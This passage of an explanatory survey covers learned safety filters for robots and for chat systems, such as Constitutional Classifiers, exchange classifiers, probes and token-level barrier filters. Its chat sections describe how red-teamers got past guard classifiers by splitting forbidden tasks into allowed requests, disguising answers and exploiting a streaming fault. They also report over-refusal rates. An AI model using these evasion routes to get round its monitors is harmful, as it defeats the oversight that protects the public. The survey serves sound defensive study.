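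The human-centred filter kept failures near zero, significantly fewer than in the unassisted group. It was not significantly safer than the last-resort filter, so its advantage over that filter is in how the interventions feel. It also did not significantly reduce collisions with the other car. Oh et al. had trained it to treat that car as part of the surroundings rather than as a worst-case opponent. Training against a worst-case opponent would have brought back the freezing robot problem, because the filter would never have allowed overtaking.

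Filters for robot hands can involve the same kind of trade-off, with fewer dropped objects but also fewer targets reached. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a hand with 16 joints to move objects such as a lightbulb and a wineglass into target positions between its fingers. Their filter is a second network that adds a correction to each command, with a weight that an operator can adjust. They tested the hand for 13.3 hours on 4,800 targets. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of targets reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46.

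### Filters that work from camera images

When failure is a spill, engineers have no distance to measure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learned the state, the predictions and the definition of failure as well as the safety value. Their *latent safety filter* is named after the latent state z, a set of numbers into which a neural network compresses the camera images. They built it in three steps:

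1. Train a *world model* on recordings of the robot. One part of it compresses images into z, and another predicts the next z from the current one and the action.
2. Train a classifier ℓ(z) on images labelled as failures or non-failures, so that ℓ is negative when a failure is visible.
3. Learn the safety value by trying out actions inside the world model's predictions instead of on the real robot.

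The third step uses almost the same recursion as reachability analysis:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the predicted next state and E is the average over the predictions. V can turn negative before anything has visibly gone wrong. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen over.

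To see how much accuracy the filter lost by relying on images, Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with only three state variables, for which they could compute the exact answer. From 250 starting states where a crash was still avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it in 240, and a learned filter that received the true state avoided it in 246. The loss was small, but the training recordings covered the car's movements well. When the researchers removed all right turns from the recordings, the filter treated a crash as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it.

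In 50 trials of the block task, the unfiltered base model toppled a block in 36% and completed the lift safely in the other 64%. With the filter, it toppled a block in 20% and completed the lift safely in 80%. A competing filter, which estimated the probability of failure, reduced violations to 22%, but only at a setting that left 70% of the lifts unfinished.

The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. Their 1,300 training recordings included 150 in which the arm spilled sweets. They deliberately trained one base model with a sealed bag, so that it learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. This model spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet each. A better-trained base model spilled one sweet in total, with or without the filter, which suggests that the filter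 seldom interfered with it.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised these as similar bags, while the world model had no data on how they move. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns more generally that a world model can produce false predictions in unfamiliar situations, so the filter judges dangerous actions to be safe.

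The compression can also lose information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a latent filter can distinguish two situations only if the image encoder represents them differently. If the encoder's output z doesn't record whether a cup is full, the filter has to treat full and empty cups alike, so it will either restrict harmless movements of empty cups or allow full ones to spill.

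### Constraints in plain language

A latent filter trained to prevent spills has to be retrained before it can prevent anything else. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this need by letting the user, while the robot is running, supply an image of the situation to avoid. Most people would find it easier to describe the situation in words, such as "keep away from the wine bottle", than to supply an image.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) translates everyday-language instructions into explicit rules for a mobile robot. A language model fills in a form with the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and limits on speed and turning. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" fits the form directly, but the model has to interpret "Be quiet around the bed", which could become a rule that the robot breaks only if it is both close to the bed and moving fast. Image-recognition software then finds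 the object, and depth measurements place it on the robot's map. A predictive filter enforces the rule while the robot moves.

This design lets a person read the form and notice a mistake, but if nobody does, the filter will enforce the wrong rule. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't formally guarantee permanent safety, because it looks only a short time ahead and samples actions at random. They argue that this matters little in practice because their robot can stop within a few steps. That is reasonable for a slow robot on wheels, but stopping wouldn't help a robot arm that has already tipped a full glass.

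Tabbara and colleagues make the safety value, Q, depend directly on the user's words, without an explicit rule. They use the part of π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, that combines images, text and the arm's position into a set of numbers, z. A network trained on z estimates Q, so the same action in the same scene can score differently depending on whether the user wrote "avoid the milk box" or "avoid the wine bottle". If the proposed action scores too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the original.

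They tested the filter in simulation on 50 scenes per task, with a base controller that ignored the constraint.

| Task | Runs that kept the constraint, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block, avoiding named objects | 24% → 54% | 100% → 40% | 18% |
| Wipe a table, avoiding named objects | 16% → 28% | 62% → 6% | 13% |
| Stack three blocks in the stated order | 0% → 80% | 0% → 52% | 32% |
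| Stack four blocks in the stated order | 0% → 64% | 0% → 0% | 69% |

In the first two tasks, a run with a collision can still count as a success, while in the wiping task success is the share of dirt removed. The filter performed poorly in the wiping task, where it prevented few collisions and kept the robot from doing most of the wiping. Perception was only part of the problem, since a version given the objects' exact positions still collided in 48% of runs and removed only about 9% of the dirt.

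In the block-moving task, the filter did respond to the wording of the constraint. When the controller steered the arm towards an object named in the constraint, the arm hit it in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for an unnamed object. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished named objects from unnamed ones. Tabbara and colleagues describe the transfer to new constraints as partial, which seems to overstate the result for this task.

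A filter that could interpret any sentence would also need to detect any kind of failure. The researchers tested eleven vision-language models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation of a stated constraint. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate overall, detected 56.4% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but also flagged about 64% of the safe images. They therefore trained their filters with exact distances from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have.

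### When corrections cause the task to fail

A filter can keep a robot safe but still make it fail its task by moving it into a position its training data doesn't cover. Suppose the arm carries a sponge straight to a basket in every demonstration, and the filter pushes it sideways to avoid a vase. The next camera image shows the arm in a position that no demonstration includes, so the base model's next proposed action may be poor. The filter may then make further corrections that take the arm even further from the training data. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also warns that a robot can drift far from its intended behaviour while a filter is constantly active.

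In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a real arm with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. Their filter located the obstacle with a camera, fitted one ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper, and used a control barrier function to keep the two apart. The arm collided in every run without the filter and in none with it.

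Avoiding the collision often meant failing the task. π0.5 got the sponge into the basket in 30% of runs without the filter, despite colliding, and in 5% of runs with it.

The researchers then changed the demonstrations but not the filter. They trained each version of a model on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more. The additional 150 were either more ordinary demonstrations, obstacle-free movements along curved or offset paths, or movements over and around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

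| Task and base model | No filter | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With 20 runs, a difference of 10 percentage points is two runs, so the ranking of the last two columns is uncertain. The gain over ordinary demonstrations is much larger and appears in every row. The gain also carried over between tasks. π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs when half its demonstrations were ordinary drawer movements and the other half showed the sponge task with obstacles.

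Huang and colleagues support the method with a short mathematical argument. Let p₀ be the distribution of situations in the ordinary demonstrations, p₁ the distribution in the new ones, and q the distribution the robot meets when the filter is running. If a fraction β of the training data is new, then

TV((1−β)p₀ + βp₁, q) ≤ (1−β)TV(p₀, q) + βTV(p₁, q)

where TV measures how much two distributions differ. So if the new demonstrations are closer than the old ones to what the robot will meet, adding any amount of them improves the match. Developers can't check that condition in advance, because q depends on the model, the filter and the obstacles. A better match doesn't ensure success either, so the case for the method rests mainly on the experiments.

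Training on varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on obstacle avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates fell to 50% and 35%.

The filter can also run while the base model trains. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) and *FAITH* (2026), the base model trains by reinforcement learning while the filter corrects its actions, so it can learn strategies that don't trigger unnecessary corrections. This needs many practice runs, whereas Huang and colleagues needed only recorded demonstrations. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) leaves the base model unchanged. It learns a score that identifies situations from which the model can still finish its task, and a recovery filter steers the robot back towards them.

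### Which guarantees survive

A filter can still guarantee that the robot never carries out an action its rule rejects if engineers keep that rule separate from everything learned. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), written by employees of a robotics company, describes a system in which a learned world model ranks candidate actions. A fixed check, based on the robot's shape, joint limits and braking, then removes the inadmissible ones. Errors in the world model can only change which permitted action the robot takes. In 600 simulated episodes, the whole system completed tasks 7 percentage points more often than the fixed check alone.

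This guarantee covers compliance with the rule, but physical safety also depends on what the sensors detect. Zhong and colleagues assume that space the sensor reports as free is free, to within the sensor's stated confidence. The barrier function on Huang and colleagues' arm keeps an ellipsoid around the gripper from overlapping an ellipsoid around a detected obstacle, so it doesn't help if the camera software misses the vase or the arm's elbow hits it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the base model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of an image influence its output, to separate the target object from the obstacles. If that separation is wrong, the barrier function will keep the robot away from the wrong things.

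Learning the safety value weakens the guarantee further. Oh and colleagues prove that with the exact Q and V, their filter keeps the car in the largest safe set and always has an action it can permit. But they state that the guarantee depends on the learned function being valid, and a trained network only approximates Q and V. If the network overestimates the safety of a single action, the car may leave the safe set and be unable to return.

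When the state, the predictions and the definition of failure are also learned, even a perfectly computed safety value would give assurance only relative to the training data. The latent filter's recursion also averages over predicted futures, whereas reachability analysis takes the worst case. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several predictions to make the filter more cautious, but this would still cover only what the world model can predict. They say their filter lacks formal assurances because errors in the world model, the classifier and the safety value can combine. The filter isn't strictly least-restrictive, since they made it intervene before V reaches zero to allow for these errors.

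The filter remains independent of the base model. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter, without retraining it, with a person operating the arm remotely and with both the good and the bad base models. However, the evidence that it works is a count of spills, and 15 runs per model are too few to learn much about rare failures.

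## Classifiers that screen what chat systems say

Companies that run chat systems can measure how often a filter fails much more accurately than a robotics laboratory can, because they can test it on millions of real conversations and pay people to attack it hundreds of thousands of times. But a chat filter normally works without a safe set. It judges only the text written so far and has no model of where the conversation could go next.

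The monitor in such a filter is usually a *guard model*, a classifier trained to label the inputs or outputs of a chat system. Developers can use a hosted service, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, or download a model and run it themselves, such as Llama Guard. Both cover a wide range of everyday harms, and the developer decides what happens when content is flagged.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* began with the much narrower aim of stopping a chatbot from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is the easiest chat filter to examine closely because Anthropic has published its design, its drawbacks and many of its failures, but nearly all of the evidence comes from the company's own staff.

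### One message, from prompt to verdict

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier in front of the base model and another behind it. Suppose a pupil asks this system why acid rain damages limestone:

1. The input classifier processes the whole prompt and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses and the base model writes nothing.
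2. The base model starts its reply, producing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It may also refuse by itself, because its training covers dangerous requests too.
3. After each token, the output classifier scores the reply so far. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply there.
4. If both scores stay below their thresholds, the pupil receives the whole reply and notices nothing.

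Because users see the reply as the model writes it, the output classifier has to judge unfinished text. It learns to estimate, from the first k tokens, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful:

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful, and training penalises wrong estimates at every k. These estimates are a little like the safety value in the latent filter for robots, which turned negative when the blocks began to tip. A robot needs that early warning because stopping takes time, whereas a chat system can stop between tokens but can't take back text the user has already seen.

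To measure how much harmful text gets out this way, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to attack prompts and cut each stopped reply at the token where the output classifier fired. A language model still judged 117 of the shortened replies harmful, so the system stopped too late in about 1.2% of attacks.

### From a list of rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, producing them at scale and getting around suppliers' checks. The permitted topics include common medicines, school chemistry, cooking and the safe storage of cleaning products. Without the permitted topics, a classifier could learn to treat chemistry itself as a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues found that leaving them out also made the classifiers worse at stopping attacks.

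The developers then turn the rules into training examples:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every topic on both lists, and then writes answers to them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals, which would blur the difference between harmful and harmless examples.
3. Software produces variants of each example, by translating it, rewording it or applying known *jailbreaks*, which are ways of writing a prompt to get around safeguards.
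4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations, which they collect from contractors, and fine-tune a language model on the whole set to tell harmful text from harmless.

With this method, the developers don't need a large collection of real requests for weapons. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples. People can also read the rules and argue about them, which is hard to do with a neural network's weights.

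But the classifier enforces its rules less reliably than the robot's monitor enforced the speed limit. The monitor evaluated its inequality directly, while the classifier learns only from examples that another model generated from the rules, so it may misapply the rules to prompts unlike those examples. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, larger classifiers and more varied training data reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

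### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks and blocks more innocent people. Sharma and colleagues decided first how many false blocks they would accept, and then looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks:

maximise TPR(θ_in, θ_out) subject to FPR(θ_in, θ_out) ≤ limit

TPR is the share of attacks that the system blocks, FPR is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, and θ_in and θ_out are the two thresholds. Each of three collections of prompts had its own limit. On long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals. The limit was 5% on single questions from WildChat and 5 additional percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful.

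These limits reflect a judgement about how much inconvenience is acceptable, which the data can't settle. Sharma and colleagues made the opposite trade-off in an early prototype, which they built to be as hard to break as possible. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

### The 2025 system under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack that prototype, and about 183 took part actively. It offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report showed an attack that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

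Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable help with almost all of them. In their simple model, a person with full answers completes each step 95% of the time, compared with 77% for a person with the help that the most successful attacker extracted. This lowers the chance of finishing ten steps from 60% to 7%, and the relative reduction is much larger over fifty steps. The model assumes that a failed step ends the attempt, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real person could ask again. The model therefore probably exaggerates the protection for long processes.

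One report did look like a complete success. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. The fault was in the step that stops the output, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

A chatbot that refuses 44% of its traffic is unusable, so the team built a more lenient system and tested it automatically. It blocked over 95% of attacks that used methods absent from its training, compared with 14% for the base model alone. In 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased computation by 23.7%, partly because the classifiers had to process both the prompts, which averaged about 19,000 tokens, and the replies, which averaged 600.

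The main weakness of the 2025 evidence was that the system human attackers had failed to break was too strict to sell, and the sellable system had faced only automated attacks. Outside Anthropic, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) report in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* that classifier-based defences gave limited protection in their tests and caused refusals of harmless requests. They prefer to train the base model to state a request's intent before answering it. But one attack still succeeded 49% of the time against a model they had trained this way, so training alone doesn't look sufficient either.

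### Judging a reply together with its prompt

In the 2025 design, the input classifier judged only the prompt and the output classifier judged only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who exploited this weakness. Some broke a request into pieces that each looked harmless, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

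Disguises worsen the answers an attacker gets. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such methods to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference suggests that a determined attacker could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was the *exchange classifier*, a guard model that judges a response together with the conversation that prompted it. It scores the prompt first, then scores the growing reply in batches of tokens, with the prompt still included in its input. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need a new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the reply too. Running this larger model on replies increased the system's compute use by about 50%.

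They then had attackers try to get past both designs. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate.

The large numbers make this comparison look stronger than it is. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model it guards. There were also only 15 failures. If the two designs were equally good, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of them by chance about a quarter of the time. The better reason to trust the exchange classifier is that it removes a known blind spot.

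### Cascades and probes

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. A *cascade* runs a classifier that uses little compute on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer model in the second stage accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade and other improvements accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The small classifier used most of the remaining compute because it still had to process every exchange.

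A *linear probe* makes the first stage almost free. While a language model processes a token, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe takes these numbers, which the system has already paid for, and computes a weighted sum:

z = W·ψ + b

Here ψ stands for the activations, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A higher z means the text is more likely to be harmful. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

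One odd token can produce a very high score, so training uses the average of z over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. The 8 alone would give more than 99.9%. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 would give 88%, so sustained moderate scores raise the probability more than an isolated spike does. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires less memory.

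They also changed what the probe learns. Two replies can share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. The 2025 training method would push the score for that opening towards 50%, because half of the replies that begin this way end badly. The new method weights each position t by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. Harmless openings therefore barely affect the training of harmful examples, and any confident alarm in a harmless example brings a heavy penalty. The probe becomes less of a forecast and more of a detector. For text this is a sensible exchange, since stopping takes no time and a forecast would interrupt many replies that were going to end well.

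The final system combines the two ideas. The probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier, and the verdict depends on a weighted average of both scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Averaging the two scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. It also depends more on the base model than a separate classifier does. Its weights fit that model's activations, so developers have to train a new probe when they replace the model.

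| System | Base model | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious failures | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

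The clearest result here is the reduction in computation. Cunningham and colleagues also emphasise a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but those figures come from different models, rules and traffic. In their own test of the older design, the rate was 0.073%, so the comparable improvement is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. Its 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers ran on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic without blocking anything, so it counts refusals that would have happened.

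The failure counts don't show a clear difference between the last three systems. At the cascade's failure rate, attackers would have found about 1.7 serious failures in 198,000 queries, and they found one. None of the paid attackers found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert testers outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A low failure rate against one group of attackers therefore doesn't rule out a higher rate against a more skilled group.

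OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether an exchange concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and if it does, a classifier that uses more compute judges the exchange. They contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts. This difference may already be shrinking, since Anthropic's newer cyber filter starts with a probe that escalates anything related to cybersecurity.

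### Why most flags can be false

A filter that flags only 0.05% of exchanges can still be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags. Suppose a chat system handles a million exchanges, 20 of which are harmful, and its filter flags 500, including 18 of the harmful ones. The other 482 flags are false.

This filter catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. But 96% of its flags are wrong. The share that is right equals the share of harmful exchanges it catches, times how common they are, divided by the flag rate:

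0.9 × 0.00002 / 0.0005 = 0.036, or 3.6%

Harmful exchanges are so rare here that even a tiny error rate on harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the filter flagged 0.38% of a million exchanges and caught the same 18 harmful ones, 3,782 of its 3,800 flags would be false. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 18 exchanges in a million.

The figures of 20 and 18 are invented. Developers can't compute this share exactly because they don't know how many harmful exchanges they miss. But as long as serious misuse is rare, a flag is weak evidence against the person who triggered it. In this example, a company that closed accounts after a single flag would punish about 27 innocent people for every attacker.

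A cascade relies on the same arithmetic. A probe that escalates 5.5% of a million exchanges raises 55,000 alarms, nearly all of them false. Refusing all of those exchanges would be intolerable, but checking them again takes little compute.

False flags also affect some users more than others. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never see one, while a toxicologist could see several a week. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so an average over all users understates the effect on people who work closest to the forbidden topics, including many of the researchers who develop defences and treatments.

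### One model under two levels of safeguards

Because the filter is separate from the base model, a company can sell the same model with different filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic vets people and organisations before giving them direct access.

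The filter makes a very large difference in cybersecurity. In one test with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 has the same ability, but its classifiers flag these tasks and usually pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore rates Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

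This arrangement gives vetted specialists a stronger tool without giving it to everyone. It also makes a filter failure more serious, because anyone who gets past Fable 5.1's classifiers can use the full abilities of Mythos 5.1, except for whatever the model itself refuses to do.

The specification has to draw fine distinctions here, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Anthropic published a list of the harms that the cyber classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company sorts cyber requests into four groups and then allows, monitors or blocks them. Fable 5.1 permits searches for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. It blocks the same searches in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only the compiled version. Some legitimate researchers also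 work on compiled programs, and the rule blocks their searches by design. Better training wouldn't remove these blocks, because they aren't classifier errors.

The threshold also depends on the model's abilities. Anthropic expects fewer false flags with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at its launch. It expects more than with Opus 5, because it wanted a wider margin of safety for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

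Outside testers had limited success against the resulting system. An automated attacker run by Gray Swan, a security company, tried to extract answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but they found ten cases in which they could split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of these led to a working attack, and in all four a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts.

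A better classifier may not solve this problem, because an exchange classifier evaluates one conversation and each of these requests was acceptable under the rules. The harm came from combining the answers elsewhere. To detect that, a filter would have to track a person's requests across conversations, and it still would not cover what the person does with another company's model.

Classifiers are also only one layer of protection for subjects such as self-harm or illegal drugs. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production classifiers on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 94.7% of the time without instructions and 99.5% with the instructions it receives on Claude.ai, so the instructions removed about nine-tenths of the failures. The tests used single requests, so these figures don't cover attempts that build up over a conversation.

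### What a user receives after a flag

Anthropic's filters often hand a flagged request to a less capable model, whose answer the company considers less risky. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the process to users of its apps. A notice appears, the older model answers, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message.

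What happens depends on the subject and on the model:

| Subject of the request | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | No switch; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
| Building advanced language models | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

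Some of these flags will puzzle users, because the classifiers check everything the model processes, including files, search results and stored memories. A document that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a switch to the older model. If the user switches back, the original message is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. The older model has its own filter and may also refuse. People with legitimate work in biology or cybersecurity can apply for verified access, which helps established organisations more than a student with an unusual question.

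Developers who build on the models instead receive a refusal as an ordinary successful response with a code in it. The system switches to a fallback model only if the developer has set this up, so an app that ignores the code could show its users an empty answer. If the classifier fires partway through a streamed reply, the fallback model continues from the partial text, but if the app waits for complete replies, the system drops that text and the fallback model starts again. After a switch, later messages in the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, to avoid paying for another likely refusal.

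A false flag can also cost the developer money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output: those flagged for biology, for building competing AI models or for extracting the model's reasoning. Its stated reasons are that it measures few false positives in these categories and wants to make large-scale attacks expensive. But even when false positives are rare, most flags can be wrong. In the base-rate example, false flags affected fewer than one exchange in 2,000, yet 96% of the charges would have gone to innocent users. The real share could be much lower if attackers make up more of the traffic in these categories.

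The last two of those categories make it harder for competitors to build or copy models, which shows that a safety filter can also enforce rules that have little to do with public safety. When Fable 5 launched, users couldn't see when the safeguards on language-model development had affected an answer. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026, saying "We made the wrong trade-off", and began to show these switches as it already did for biology and cybersecurity. Hiding a switch makes it harder for an attacker to learn where the filter's boundary lies. But it also leaves an honest researcher with a worse answer and no reason to doubt it, so the apology seems right to me.

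## Filters that act while text is being generated

The classifiers on chat systems can stop a reply, but they can't change what the base model writes next. Several researchers have built filters that can change it by intervening at each token, and so far have tested these filters mainly on small open models.

### Text as a state, and the next token as an action

A language model writes by repeating one step. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, describe this the way control engineers describe a vehicle. The state x is the text so far, the action t is the next token, and

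xₖ₊₁ = xₖ ⊕ tₖ

where ⊕ means adding the token to the end of the text.

When a filter acts on text, the next state is certain, because adding a given word to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence. It is difficult to judge whether that sentence is safe, so the filters rely on a learned score. For a robot, engineers can often define failure exactly but struggle to predict the next state.

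Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the reply so far is "The best way is to". For simplicity, assume only three tokens can follow: "call" (as in calling a pest controller) with a probability of 50%, "spray" with 30% and "burn" with 20%.

### A barrier function for sentences

Miyaoka and Inoue score text with a function h, which is positive for acceptable text and negative for unacceptable text. Their filter changes the base model's probabilities P to

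P′(t) ∝ P(t) if h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γh(x), and 0 otherwise

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the current score must remain after one more token. The rule is a step-by-step version of the robot's control barrier function.

Suppose the wasp reply scores 0.15 so far, and would score 0.4 with "call", 0.1 with "spray" and −0.4 with "burn". If γ is 0, the filter blocks only "burn", as a plain blocklist of unacceptable continuations would. If γ is 0.5, the next score must be at least 0.075, so "spray" still passes. If γ is 1, the score cannot fall, so only "call" passes.

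After removing "burn", the filter rescales the other probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives "call" 62.5% and "spray" 37.5%. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that no other distribution satisfying the rule is closer to the base model's. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The rule also keeps h from becoming negative, if the opening text is acceptable and the filter can always find a permitted token. However, this guarantee covers only h, which is a classifier's score for the text and may be wrong.

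In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) used a sentiment classifier to compute h, aiming for positive text instead of safe text. Llama 3 8B continued the openings of 50 Reddit comments, chosen because the unfiltered model's continuations were not positive. A separate language model graded the results. With γ between 0 and 0.8, the grade for positivity rose from 0.24 to between 0.35 and 0.39. The grade for naturalness fell from 0.375 to between 0.33 and 0.36, and each token took about 0.14 seconds instead of 0.11.

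With γ set to 1, positivity reached 0.66, but each token took 0.55 seconds and one reply ended in "#fantastic story. #lovely #fun #easter". The filter required a higher score at every step, and a classifier built for tweets presumably gives hashtags like these a high score.

The classifier was also trained on complete texts, but the filter applied it to fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter might block at "clumsy". They therefore have the filter judge three tokens at a time. When choosing between two three-token candidates, the filter produced no non-positive texts, while a method that took the better of two produced non-positive texts 30% of the time.

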